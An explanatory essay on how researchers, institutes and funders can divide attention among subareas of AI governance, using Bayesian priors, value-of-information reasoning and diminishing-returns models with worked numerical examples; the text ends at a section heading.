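# How to prioritise among subareas of AI governance when none can be ignored

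## The problem and the field it arises in

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The term also refers to the field of research on these arrangements and how to improve them. The field's questions range from competition law to nuclear deterrence. No researcher, institute or funder can work on all of them, so each has to decide how much effort to give each question. This decision is harder for someone who thinks nearly all the questions matter at least a little than for someone who thinks only a handful do.

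### What the field covers

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance*, the first chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, defines AI governance both descriptively and normatively. Descriptively, it consists of policies, norms, laws and institutions, including many that have nothing to do with governments. Normatively, it is the aspiration that these lead to good decisions, which Dafoe defines as effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. In a research agenda also titled *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) distinguishes the field from neighbouring AI safety, which deals with the technical side of how to build a system, while governance deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it.

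A subarea is a group of research questions that a person or funder could choose to work on. The six below come from that agenda and from the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI was Dafoe's institute at Oxford in 2018 and is now an independent organisation in London.

| Subarea | A sample question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of international agreements | How much can outsiders observe about whether an AI system is safe? | Dafoe |
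| Crisis stability | Could AI make crises between states faster or harder to predict? | Dafoe |
| Forms of government | Would AI-enabled surveillance and persuasion make totalitarian states more resilient? | Dafoe |
| Labour and the economy | What data do governments need to understand AI's economic effects? | GovAI |
| Risk management in AI companies | How could a third party check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments? | GovAI |
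| AI agents | What part should governments play in providing shared protocols for systems that act on a user's behalf? | GovAI |

Hardly anyone knows all six subareas well enough to compare them. A labour economist's training doesn't help with crisis stability, and an expert on deterrence has little to offer on company audits. Dafoe acknowledged in the preface that the agenda covers topics beyond his expertise, and warned that some of them may get less space than their importance warrants.

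### How researchers have divided it

Dafoe's agenda divides the field into three clusters, which he explains by analogy with building a city. The *technical landscape* covers what advanced AI systems could do, when they might arrive and how hard it is to make them safe. These are inputs and constraints, like the price and strength of steel for an engineer. *AI politics* covers the competing motives of firms, governments, publics and researchers, much as developers, residents and businesses want different things from a city. *AI ideal governance* corresponds to the master plan, and covers what people would build if they could cooperate and what values their plan should serve.

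The clusters depend on one another, sometimes awkwardly. The first topic in the agenda is whether AI capabilities will improve suddenly and across the board. If they will, Dafoe writes, much of the work he later proposes on the kinds and sequence of AI systems would be unproductive, because most of the important capabilities would arrive at the same time. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to pursue that work before they know whether it would be useful.

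The agenda sets out some fifty pages of questions, but it also does not tell the field how to split its effort among them. Dafoe warns readers in the preface not to expect strong advice about what to prioritise, and says this is deliberate. He says he can recommend work to a given individual, but for the community as a whole he sees "a vast range of work that should be done", and he wants people to specialise by comparative advantage, interest and insight.

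*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Maas (2023), divides the same field by stage of work. Problem-clarifying research tries to establish what kind of challenge AI poses by studying the technology, who will deploy it, and the conditions for governing it. Option-identifying research maps the actors who could act, the levers each one holds, and how others might influence them. Prescriptive research sets priorities and drafts proposals. A single subarea can appear at every stage. On verification, for example, one researcher might study what an inspector could detect in a data centre, another might study which states could demand inspections, and a third might draft the treaty clause.

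Sorting the literature by stage, Maas found more organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals, an imbalance that Dafoe's clusters would not show. The finding is somewhat uncertain because much of the field's work is unpublished and Maas estimated the review's coverage at 70% at best. Maas also chose not to set a strict boundary for the field, and included historical studies of other technologies wherever they offered lessons for AI.

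Another common division separates "near-term" from "long-term" issues, and with them two camps of researchers. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers use this one pair of words for four different things:

- capabilities: whether a question concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further off;
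- certainty: whether the issue is well understood or speculative;
- extremity: whether to look at effects of every size or give priority to very large ones.

Each is a spectrum, and they can vary independently. Current algorithms might entrench an inequality that later generations cannot undo, or permanently change what people expect of privacy. These questions concern today's capabilities but distant impacts, so they don't fit either side of a two-way split. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own research on such questions because others had neglected them.

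Prunkl and Whittlestone also blame the two-way split for misunderstandings between researchers, such as a public quarrel between the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon, but Bostrom's argument did not assume that they would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men mainly disagreed about how important and tractable it is to work on the danger today, rather than about when it would arrive. They concede that their own four dimensions are not independent, since very large impacts tend to be the speculative ones, and that placing an issue on these dimensions requires first taking a view on contested questions.

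Other maps of the field differ more. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of more than 300 works, sorts AI governance into intrinsic, derivative and ethical security. Intrinsic security covers risks that an assessor can find in the system itself, derivative security covers risks that emerge in use, and ethical security covers risks that need a legal or institutional response. Most of the table above would fall under ethical security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, presents research priorities under technical headings in its main chapters and again by policy area.

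So the choice of which subareas to list affects which gaps people notice. A funder looking for underworked areas would notice the shortage of concrete proposals if they used Maas's scheme, and the lack of work on the lasting effects of current systems if they used Prunkl and Whittlestone's.

### Dafoe's statement of the problem

Dafoe (2020) wrote *AI Governance*, an essay on how research in the field does good, mainly for longtermists, people especially concerned with humanity's long-run future. Many of them had come to the field with one picture of advanced AI in mind, and Dafoe described two others alongside it.

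The *superintelligence perspective* centres on one or a few AI agents with cognitive abilities vastly beyond those of humans. It is most useful if progress is very fast, and the main worry is that people lose control. The *ecology perspective* describes a diverse global population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Dafoe's examples are Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, in which machine agents displace humans economically without a single moment of takeover, and Eric Drexler's forecast of many superhuman but narrow services. The *general purpose technology perspective* treats AI as a technology like steam power or electricity. On this view, even mundane systems could lower labour's share of income, make surveillance cheaper, concentrate markets or undermine nuclear stability. Dafoe thinks this perspective is closest to the view of most economists and policy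 analysts. The three are compatible, since someone who mainly fears superintelligence still has reason to study the economy and geopolitics in which it would emerge.

The perspectives correspond to different kinds of risk. *Misuse* is a person using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. An *accident* is unintended harm that the developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. In both cases there is someone to hold responsible, who could usually have acted otherwise shortly before the harm. *Structural risk* involves no such person or moment. Dafoe compares it to the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change without any person or group being clearly at fault.

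Nuclear stability is one example of how this widens the field. If AI gets better at processing satellite images and data from undersea sensors, a state may fear that a rival could destroy its nuclear forces in a first strike, and the risk of war may rise even if every system works as its makers intended. Researchers studying this risk need to understand deterrence and nuclear command and control. Antitrust is a less obvious example. Dafoe notes that competition policy towards AI companies and rivalry between great powers affect each other, so specialists in either subject can learn from the other.

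The more weight someone gives the superintelligence perspective, particularly if they think superintelligence might come soon and through rapid self-improvement, the more sense it makes to concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups likely to build such a system. Under the other two perspectives, both the risk and the chances to reduce it are spread more widely. Dafoe saw value in all three and concluded that the field needs a broad portfolio.

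He then added that breadth does not remove the need to choose, since nobody wants to fund every problem in social science and computer science. In his words, "If anything, our prioritization problem has become harder and more important." He argued that choosing is mentally easier for people who start out strongly believing that most areas don't matter at all, and that many more questions arise for people who assume by default that most areas matter to some degree. The community must therefore keep examining and debating the details of how the field should grow.

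Dafoe's "easier" describes the thinking, and a person can find a problem easy and still get it wrong. He does not say that the areas deserve equal weight, or that every area with some weight should get money. He also does not explain why the problem becomes more important, though a reason is easy to find. Someone who gives an area no weight sees no loss in neglecting it, whereas someone who thinks all the areas matter would count a bad division among them as a loss.

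Prioritising is difficult partly because the areas interact. Dafoe points out earlier in the essay that work on one problem can be a substitute for work on another or a complement to it. Progress in calming the race between AI developers lowers the burden on safety research, so the two are substitutes. Technical advances in verification make international coordination easier, so work on each makes the other more valuable. Twenty areas form 190 pairs, and nobody has worked out how most of them interact.

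### Whether "AI governance" is one category

All this assumes that the areas belong together, which one reader doubted in the comments under the essay. The essay covers several kinds of risk, under several pictures of AI, with several ways to act on them, and the reader asked why these should form a single category. The reader gave the example of people steering a Manhattan-style project to build superintelligence and people designing policy to protect equality as AI spreads through the economy, and said that grouping the two made them harder to think about.

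Another commenter defended the category on two main grounds. One was shared expertise, since either group might want to know how earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear weapons, came about. The reader replied that the history of the bomb is little help in understanding inequality, and that a discrete weapon is a poor model for development spread over many companies. The commenter largely conceded the point, agreeing that someone working on a Manhattan-style project should not start with structural inequality.

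The other argument was that nobody yet knows which problems within AI governance are most pressing, so people should specialise more once they do know, and define subfields over time. This held up better, although it concerns when to split the field and would support any loose grouping, whatever its borders. At the end of the exchange, the reader suggested that AI governance might mean all the non-technical work that AI risk calls for. The defender called this more or less a favourite definition, and the reader accepted it but doubted that any positive definition would cover the same work.

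In his handbook chapter, Dafoe makes a better case for the umbrella than the commenter did. He argues that the missing pieces for any one challenge may be scattered across many disciplines and policy areas, and that work on present problems often carries over to extreme ones. This argument requires only that useful connections turn up often enough, and in places that are hard to predict, not that every pair of subareas share expertise.

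Researchers in AI governance have begun to specialise, though it is doubtful that anyone first settled which problems are most pressing. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews the governance of AI agents as a research area of its own and dates the area's literature from 2020. It excludes drones, autonomous vehicles and generative AI to keep the area distinct. In 2025, GovAI set up separate teams for risk management and threat modelling. It expects much of the risk management team's work to concern how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU, which suggests that outside demand partly determined how the work was divided.

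### Who decides where attention goes

Attention here means the researcher time and money that an area receives. Several kinds of decision-maker allocate it, and they face different versions of the problem.

Funders see more of the field than anyone else but have the least direct control over it. *help us find founders for new ai safety projects*, an appeal on behalf of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), says that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications for them. A funder can therefore be quite sure that an area matters and still have nobody to pay, but it can advertise for applicants. According to ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10–30 million on projects about global health and wellbeing in a world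 transformed by AI, and its call lists sample topics such as helping poorer countries adapt to disrupted labour markets. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) also invites applications, for technical research, with a list of questions that applicants may depart from if their work serves the same scientific aim.

Institutes have to turn priorities into jobs. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, and the institute hopes to grow it by another 25–50% in 2026, or between four and nine researchers. It wants to keep investing in four existing lines of work (risk management, threat modelling, US policy and the economics of AI) and would like to enter four new areas (society's resilience to AI, the use of AI by states, the automation of AI research, and innovation and growth). At best, that growth would provide about one new person for each of the eight areas.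 A small institute cannot give an area 3% of its effort as a funder can, because the smallest useful commitment is roughly one person, and the institute has to find someone suitable who wants the job.

Government bodies choose priorities within a mandate. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists three factors: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it particularly worse, and whether a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver the solution. Its six risk domains are cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Neither antitrust nor nuclear stability has its own heading. The third factor depends more on the institute than on the world, so a grave risk could still fall outside its remit. Policymakers also work to deadlines. Partnership on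 AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* starts from the year's summits and codes of practice, where decisions on access to computing power and the labelling of synthetic content are due whether or not the research is ready.

Individual researchers can prioritise mostly by fit. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe advises them to prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and that match their comparative advantage and interests. His simplest rule of thumb is to begin with the question they find most gripping. Researchers employed by an institute can still have much of this freedom. GovAI's job description *Research Fellow* offers substantial autonomy in selecting projects, though it also expects fellows to help drive the institute's core priorities. This freedom creates a problem for anyone planning at a higher level, because if many researchers share a background, they are likely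 to be drawn to the same questions. Each can follow Dafoe's rule sensibly while the field as a whole gives other questions too little attention.

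## The difference between zero weight, small weight and no attention

People leave an area of research out of their plans for different reasons. For example, an institute may have nobody working on whether AI would make totalitarian states more resilient. A person who believes AI could never have this effect gives the area zero weight. A person who puts the chance at 1% gives it small weight. A person who thinks the effect quite likely, but advises the institute not to hire for it this year because no suitable historian has applied, gives it considerable weight but no attention.

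Zero weight is enough reason to give an area no attention, but an outsider can infer very little about an area's weight from seeing no work on it. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Four experts rated access control, which limits who can reach an AI system and how. On average, they gave it 4.75 out of 5 for importance, but only 2.75 for the likelihood that $10 million over two years would bring measurable advances. A funder with $10 million could reasonably give access control nothing and still rank it among the most important areas on the list.

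The same survey left 29 areas unranked because they received fewer than three ratings on importance or tractability. These include methods for preventing AI from concentrating power and tests of how well AI systems can automate AI research. A reader who looks only at the ranking may assume that experts rated them poorly.

Dafoe described the easier version of the problem as one in which a "strong prior" gives most areas zero weight. A prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing the evidence. He may have meant zero loosely, since people who say an area doesn't matter seldom mean that nothing could change their minds. But a prior of exactly zero has consequences that a very small one does not.

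### Why no evidence can raise a zero

Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone should assign to a claim after seeing some evidence. Let M be the claim that an area matters, in the sense that work on it could prevent serious harm, and let E be the evidence. Then:

P(M given E) = P(E given M) × P(M) ÷ [P(E given M) × P(M) + P(E given not-M) × P(not-M)]

Suppose someone gives crisis stability a 1% chance of mattering, and then an automated sensor contributes to a false alarm of a nuclear attack. Suppose also that such an incident has a 20% chance of happening if crisis stability matters and a 1% chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that crisis stability matters rises from 1% to (0.20 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99), or about 17%.

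If the prior is zero, the top of the fraction is zero however well the evidence fits. The table shows what happens as more evidence of the same strength comes in, assuming the incidents are independent.

| Prior that the area matters | After one incident | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People with priors of 10% and 0.1% start out disagreeing by a factor of 100 but nearly agree after three incidents. Someone with a prior of zero stays at zero however many incidents occur.

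In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (1980) proposed, as a rule of probability, that when a quantity can take only a finite set of values, nobody should give any of them a probability of zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Lindley made an exception for logic. For example, once a calculation has established the millionth digit of pi, it is reasonable to give the other nine digits a probability of zero. Hardly any claim about the importance of a research area has that kind of proof.

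Lindley's main example is a scientist who is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros works like a series of fair coin tosses. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. This breaks no rule of probability, so the fault must be in the prior. Allowing for a biased coin fixes this case, but the scientist still cannot learn that a sequence strictly alternates, because tosses of a biased coin are independent, and each further repair leaves some other pattern with zero prior weight.

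People often give a subarea zero weight because it wouldn't matter if their view of the world were right. If they are uncertain about that view, the weight should be small instead. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a version of the superintelligence perspective on which antitrust policy makes no difference. If they reason only within that perspective, antitrust gets zero. But if they think antitrust would have a 30% chance of mattering were the perspective wrong, the overall probability that it matters is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%.

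Zeros also make disagreements impossible to settle. Lindley points out that two scientists can settle a disagreement by finding an experiment whose result they predict differently, but only if neither has ruled out the other's view entirely. The same applies to two funders who disagree about crisis stability. If one starts at 1% and the other at 5%, they can agree on what would change their minds, but if one starts at zero, the other has no reason to collect evidence to persuade them.

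Cromwell's rule does not help with areas that nobody has thought of. O'Brien and colleagues started with a list of 105 areas, prepared with the help of about 15 experts, and their respondents still named 16 more. Until then, the list's compilers had assigned those 16 no probability at all, which is different from assigning them zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a version of the theory that allows such gaps, provided that a person could fill them later without contradicting their existing probabilities. An area that nobody has examined is better recorded as a gap than as a zero, because a gap can still be filled with any probability consistent with the others.

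### What it costs to give up the zeros

Someone who stops assigning zero weights has far more to think about, because *n* areas with some weight form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Five areas form 10 pairs and 105 areas form 5,460, so a list 21 times as long has 546 times as many pairs.

Someone who only wants a ranking doesn't need all those comparisons. They can score each area separately, as the survey's respondents did, or use a sorting procedure that compares two areas at a time. About 600 comparisons are enough to rank 105 areas if the judgements are consistent, meaning that an area which beats another also beats everything ranked below that other area.

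The full number of pairs matters because areas interact, which separate scores cannot show. Lindley observes that people often assume two things are independent without noticing, as when a scientist ignores a colleague's paper while thinking about their own. Anyone who scores areas separately makes that assumption about every pair. Verification and international coordination, for example, are each more useful with the other, so an assessor who scores them in isolation may reject both.

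Even scoring the areas separately would take one researcher about four years, at two weeks for each of the 105 areas. Spending two weeks on each pair would take about 210 years. O'Brien and colleagues also deliberately left out governance, so a list covering both technical and governance areas would be longer.

A large team could finish sooner, but it would be short of people who know the areas. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and got answers from 53, whom they encouraged to skip areas outside their expertise. The respondents made 546 assessments, about five per area. If all 53 had assessed every area, there would have been 5,565.

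The assessments also go out of date. The survey closed in March 2025, and when O'Brien and colleagues published it in May, they listed new problems it had missed, such as those raised by reasoning models like DeepSeek's R1. A researcher who spent four years assessing one area at a time would have to start again with the first.

### Deciding which areas to assess

One way to reduce the work is to ask, before studying an area, whether the study would be worth its cost. Decision theorists call the benefit of finding something out before making a choice the *value of information*. Information has value in this sense only if it might change the choice. The resulting rule is to assess an area only if

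chance that the assessment changes the allocation × gain from the change > cost of the assessment

Suppose a study takes 0.1 researcher-years, or about five weeks, and a change in the allocation would on average do as much good as three extra researcher-years. If the study has a 5% chance of changing the allocation, it is worth 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 researcher-years and the institute should do it. At 2%, it is worth only 0.06 and the institute should skip it. The break-even chance is about 3.3%.

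The chance in this rule is the chance that the study changes what the institute does, not the chance that the area matters. An institute might be certain that an area matters and still gain nothing from studying it, because it has nobody to hire whatever the study finds. But the two chances are connected. Suppose the institute would move a researcher to the area only if it thought the area had at least a 20% chance of mattering, and it currently thinks the chance is 1%. If it expected a study to raise this figure on average, it should have raised the figure already, so the possible results, weighted by how likely they are, must average 1%. The study can therefore end with a figure of 20% or more at most one time in 20, which gives the 5% in the example. If the institute starts at 0.4%, the limit is 2%, and the study isn't worth doing.

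The institute that skips the study still gives the area a small weight. It thinks the area has a 0.4% chance of mattering, but has decided that the study would cost more than it is worth. If studies became cheaper, or the institute came to control more money, the same 0.4% could justify one. With a prior of zero, no study would be worthwhile at any price, because no finding could raise the probability above zero.

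A funder who allocates the time of fifty researchers should look into more of the unlikely areas than one person choosing their next project, because the funder gains more from a correction. Sharing results also makes these areas more worthwhile to study. A study worth 0.06 researcher-years to one institute is worth 0.12 to two institutes in the same position, which is more than the time it takes. If each institute considers only its own benefit, neither will do the study, though both would be better off if they split the work.

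The rule's weakness is that its inputs are guesses. In the example, the institute should do the study at 5% and skip it at 2%, and few people could tell those figures apart for an area they barely know. The rule is most useful when an area is far from the break-even point. Closer to it, a quick look can help. At two days each, one person could look at all 105 areas in about a working year, then spend two weeks on each of the 20 that seemed most likely to change the plan. This would take less than two years instead of four, but it would miss some areas whose importance is not obvious in two days.

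An institute could also ask whether the quick look was worth two days, and whether that question was worth an afternoon, but at some point it has to stop calculating and follow a habit.

### The case for ignoring areas without a calculation

The economist Herbert Simon argued that people make decisions with limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate, and that a sensible method has to suit those limits. He called this *bounded rationality*. One such method is *satisficing*, which means setting a standard, going through the options one by one, and stopping once enough of them meet it.

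For an institute that can staff four areas, satisficing takes much less time than a full comparison. If about one area in five would meet its standard, it can expect to find its four after studying about 20, which takes 40 weeks at two weeks each, and it doesn't need to assess the other 85. But the order of the search largely determines the result. People tend to start with what they know, so an institute founded by lawyers might fill its four places with legal questions before it looks at anything else.

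The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection to the Bayesian approach, which is that nobody can meet its requirements. People would need to hold beliefs as precise as a decimal number, make those beliefs fit together perfectly, and know every truth of logic. One reply is that an unreachable ideal can still be worth aiming at. Another is that philosophers can make the theory more realistic one step at a time. For an institute, the sensible first step is to give up the precision. It can sort areas into "likely", "unlikely" and "not examined" without percentages and still keep small weights and gaps separate from zeros.

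Lindley also gives a mathematical reason for ignoring small probabilities. If there is a small chance *e* that a simple model of the world is wrong, someone who reasons as if the model were certainly right will get any other probability wrong by less than 2*e*. When *e* is 1%, their forecasts will be off by less than two percentage points, which they could hardly notice.

But this limit applies to probabilities, and research priorities also depend on how much is at stake. If an area has a 1% chance of preventing a harm of 1,000 units, ignoring it adds 10 units of expected harm, twice as much as ignoring an area that is certain to prevent a harm of five. Lindley's result is therefore a good reason to leave unlikely possibilities out of a forecast, but a much weaker one for leaving them out of a research plan.

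The more serious danger is that people never return to an area they have skipped. Following Cromwell's rule allows evidence to change an estimate, but only if someone notices the evidence and understands its significance. In the example above, a false alarm raised the weight of crisis stability from 1% to 17% because someone did both. An institute with nobody who follows nuclear policy might do neither, and its estimate would then be as fixed at 1% as it would have been at zero.

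Neglect can also sustain itself. If nobody works on an area, there are no findings to make others take it more seriously, and newcomers may take the lack of research as a sign that there is nothing to find. Later attempts to fill the gap don't always succeed. When O'Brien and colleagues saw that some categories were getting few answers, they invited 45 more experts in those fields, but they still could not score 29 areas, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy.

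### Review dates and trigger events

When an institute skips an area, it can guard against this by deciding then when it will look again. A *review date* is a fixed day on which someone reconsiders the area whatever has happened. A *trigger event* is an event the institute writes down in advance as a reason to reconsider the area at once.

Lindley's advice on models supports the use of triggers. He accepts that people must work with simplified models that assign some possibilities zero probability, and asks only that they be ready to abandon a model when unexpected data make it doubtful. An institute follows this advice when it plans as if crisis stability did not matter but still watches for false alarms.

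A good trigger has to be much more likely to occur if the area matters than if it doesn't. Surprise alone is not enough. Lindley shows this with two more sequences that a coin-tossing model makes equally improbable, one that alternates ones and zeros and one that has ones in exactly the prime-numbered places. The alternating sequence suggests another explanation that is reasonably likely to be true, so the scientist should investigate. Lindley thinks the prime-number sequence suggests no such explanation, so the scientist can only note that something odd has happened. The institute should therefore write down what each trigger would be evidence for. Otherwise, any striking AI news could reopen every area on the list.

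A non-expert also has to be able to recognise the trigger, since the area was skipped to avoid employing an expert. For verification, the trigger could be "Two rival governments open talks on limiting AI", which any newspaper reader would notice. "Deterrence becomes less stable" would not work as a trigger for crisis stability, because recognising it takes expertise.

Triggers are less useful when change is gradual. Structural risks may never produce a single event that could serve as a trigger. For example, a market can become concentrated through a hundred small acquisitions, none of which would stand out. In some areas, the first clear sign may be the disaster itself, and a trigger would then come too late to help.

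Review dates can catch gradual change, and they can also catch changes in researchers' understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in 1915 Einstein became more confident in general relativity when he worked out that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. Philosophers treat this as a problem for the Bayesian rule that people should change their beliefs only when they get new evidence. Similarly, an area can deserve more weight at an institute because someone has thought harder about it, even if nothing has happened in the world. No trigger event would mark such a change, but a researcher might make it at a scheduled review.

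Reviews also take time. If an institute has skipped 85 areas and spends two days on each every two years, it uses 85 working days a year, more than a third of one researcher's time. It can reduce this by reviewing slow-moving areas less often than fast-moving ones. The value-of-information rule can help to set the dates, because the longer an institute goes without looking at an area, the more likely another look is to change its plans. A study with a 2% chance of changing them today might have a 4% chance in two years, which would put it above the break-even point in the earlier example.

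Institutes could also share the work. O'Brien and colleagues suggested keeping their survey permanently open, updating it continuously and letting respondents add areas to the list. Each institute could then check its skipped areas against the latest ratings instead of assessing them all again. This would help least with areas that attract few raters, so an institute would still need its own review dates for those.

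## What one more researcher adds to an area

An institute that gives some weight to several areas still has to decide where its next researcher should go. The best choice is the area with the highest marginal value, which is the good that one more unit of attention does there, given the work already under way. That may not be the area with the greatest weight. If forty people already study risk management in AI companies, a newcomer will probably find that others have taken the most promising questions. If only five people study verification, a sixth may still find several good questions open.

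### Three factors and their product

Marginal value is hard to estimate directly, so people often split it into importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives careers advice, defines each factor as a ratio, and calls the first two scale and solvability:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
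- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra researcher

When the three factors are multiplied, the share solved and the percentage increase cancel, which leaves the good done per extra researcher. Suppose a full solution to verification would be worth 1,000 units of good, a 1% increase in work would solve 0.1% of the problem, and 20 people work on it. One more person is a 5% increase, which solves 0.5% of the problem and does 5 units of good. If 200 people worked on it and the other two factors stayed the same, one more person would be a 0.5% increase and do half a unit of good.

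*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* expresses the same factors as derivatives. Their product then equals the marginal value whatever the relationship between work and results, so the framework is a definition and makes no predictions by itself. Predicting anything requires specifying how tractability changes as an area grows.

80,000 Hours designed the framework for choosing among global problems, but its *How to choose which world problem to focus on* adds that the same steps can compare projects within one area, such as research into malaria and into HIV. A funder can therefore use them on subareas of AI governance, provided the subareas are defined at a similar breadth. A narrow problem picked for its promise tends to rank above a broad one, as malaria ranks above global health, so someone could make a favourite subarea rank first by defining it narrowly.

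### Why returns tend to diminish

Owen Cotton-Barratt studied how returns change with effort in a series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. He began with a single problem whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten. In his model, researchers solve the problem completely once they have spent some threshold amount on it, and get nothing before that. Suppose the threshold lies between a lowest plausible amount L and a highest plausible amount H, and is equally likely to fall within any doubling in between. Then

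chance of success by the time they have spent z = ln(z/L) ÷ ln(H/L)

If the threshold for success lies between 1 and 100 researcher-years, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it, ten researcher-years give an even chance of success. The second researcher-year adds 15 percentage points, as much as the eleventh through twentieth combined.

Differentiating gives 1 ÷ (z × ln(H/L)) as the chance that one more unit of work brings success. This chance is inversely proportional to the work already done, so after ten years it is a tenth of what it was after one. The formula gives the chance as estimated before any work starts. A team that has worked for ten years without success can rule out the easier half of the range, so its chance of succeeding in the next year is about 4% instead of 2%.

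Cotton-Barratt argues that the same curve appears across a field of many problems, but for a different reason. Suppose ten problems take one researcher-year each, ten take ten years and ten take a hundred, and that solving each group brings the same benefit. The three groups take 10, 100 and 1,000 researcher-years respectively, so every tenfold increase in resources does about the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt calls this the law of logarithmic returns and expects it to hold "over a reasonable range" as long as no single discovery is far bigger than the rest.

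Returns to research can be roughly logarithmic even if researchers don't choose their problems well. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which researchers worked on all of them at once. When total effort rose fivefold, from 200 units to 1,000, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, compared with a fifth under a strict logarithmic law.

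Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes mostly from science and industry. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt is unsure how much of it is due to easy discoveries running out. None of his examples tests whether the pattern holds for policy research.

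The law is also least reliable in young fields, and most subareas of AI governance are young. Cotton-Barratt reports a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. If progress in young fields also follows a square root, an area with sixteen times as many researchers as another of equal weight has a quarter of its marginal value, rather than a sixteenth. Neglectedness would still matter, but much less. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on 80,000 Hours' definitions, also argues that the organisation gives this factor too much importance.

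### Splitting fifty researchers, and ten

Suppose a funder is choosing among three areas, with invented figures for weight and existing work:

| Area | Weight (w) | Existing work (b) | Marginal value at the start (w/b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management in AI companies | 6 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Verification | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Crisis stability | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |

If returns are logarithmic, the value of an area is w ln(b + x), where b is the existing work and x is the new work. The weight w has to combine importance with tractability, because it determines how much good each doubling of total work does. More neglected areas have a smaller b. The marginal value of new work is the derivative, w/(b + x).

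The funder has 50 new units of work to allocate. In the best split, all areas that receive new work end with the same marginal value, λ, since otherwise moving some work to an area with a higher marginal value would do more good. An area with weight w, b existing units and x new units then has w/(b + x) = λ, so its total should be w/λ units. The three totals must add up to 100 units, 50 existing and 50 new, and the weights add up to 10. So 10/λ = 100, and λ is 0.1. The areas should end with 60, 30 and 10 units. Subtracting the existing work leaves 20 new units for risk management, 25 for verification and 5 for crisis stability.

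New work makes up the shortfall in existing work, so that the total for each area matches its weight. Verification gets the most new work, although it has half the weight of risk management.

With only ten new units, the same steps give λ = 10/60 and totals of 36, 18 and 6. But risk management already has 40 units, and the funder cannot take four of them away. Risk management therefore gets no new units, and the funder repeats the calculation for the other two areas. Their combined weight is 4, and they will share 20 units (10 existing and 10 new), so 4/λ = 20 and λ is 0.2. Verification should end with 15 units and crisis stability with the 5 it already has, so all ten new units go to verification. One more unit would then add 0.2 in either of those areas, compared with 0.15 in risk management.

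So the area with more than half of the total weight gets nothing, and neither does the area with the least, even though its weight isn't zero. If the budget grows, work on crisis stability starts after the tenth unit and work on risk management after about the seventeenth.

A funder is unlikely to know the weights this precisely. To show how much a mistake would matter, the table compares some simpler rules with the best split.

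| Rule for the new work | Value lost with fifty units | Value lost with ten units |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to weight | 3% | 26% |
| Equal shares | 6% | 23% |
| Everything to verification | 15% | none |
| Everything to risk management | 43% | 59% |

A funder with fifty units can come close to the best result with any reasonable spread, but a funder with ten can lose about a quarter of the value by spreading them. Putting everything into the area with the greatest weight is the worst rule in both columns.

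Even so, the framework may be too coarse to separate these areas. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. It treats a gap of three points or less (about a factor of thirty) as a close call. The starting marginal values in the example differ by a factor of four, or 1.2 points. The scale suits larger contrasts, such as the one 80,000 Hours draws between global health, with about $300 billion of spending a year, and factory farming, with under $100 million. Among subareas of AI governance, it can identify a few extreme cases but will leave many ties.

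### Thresholds and critical mass

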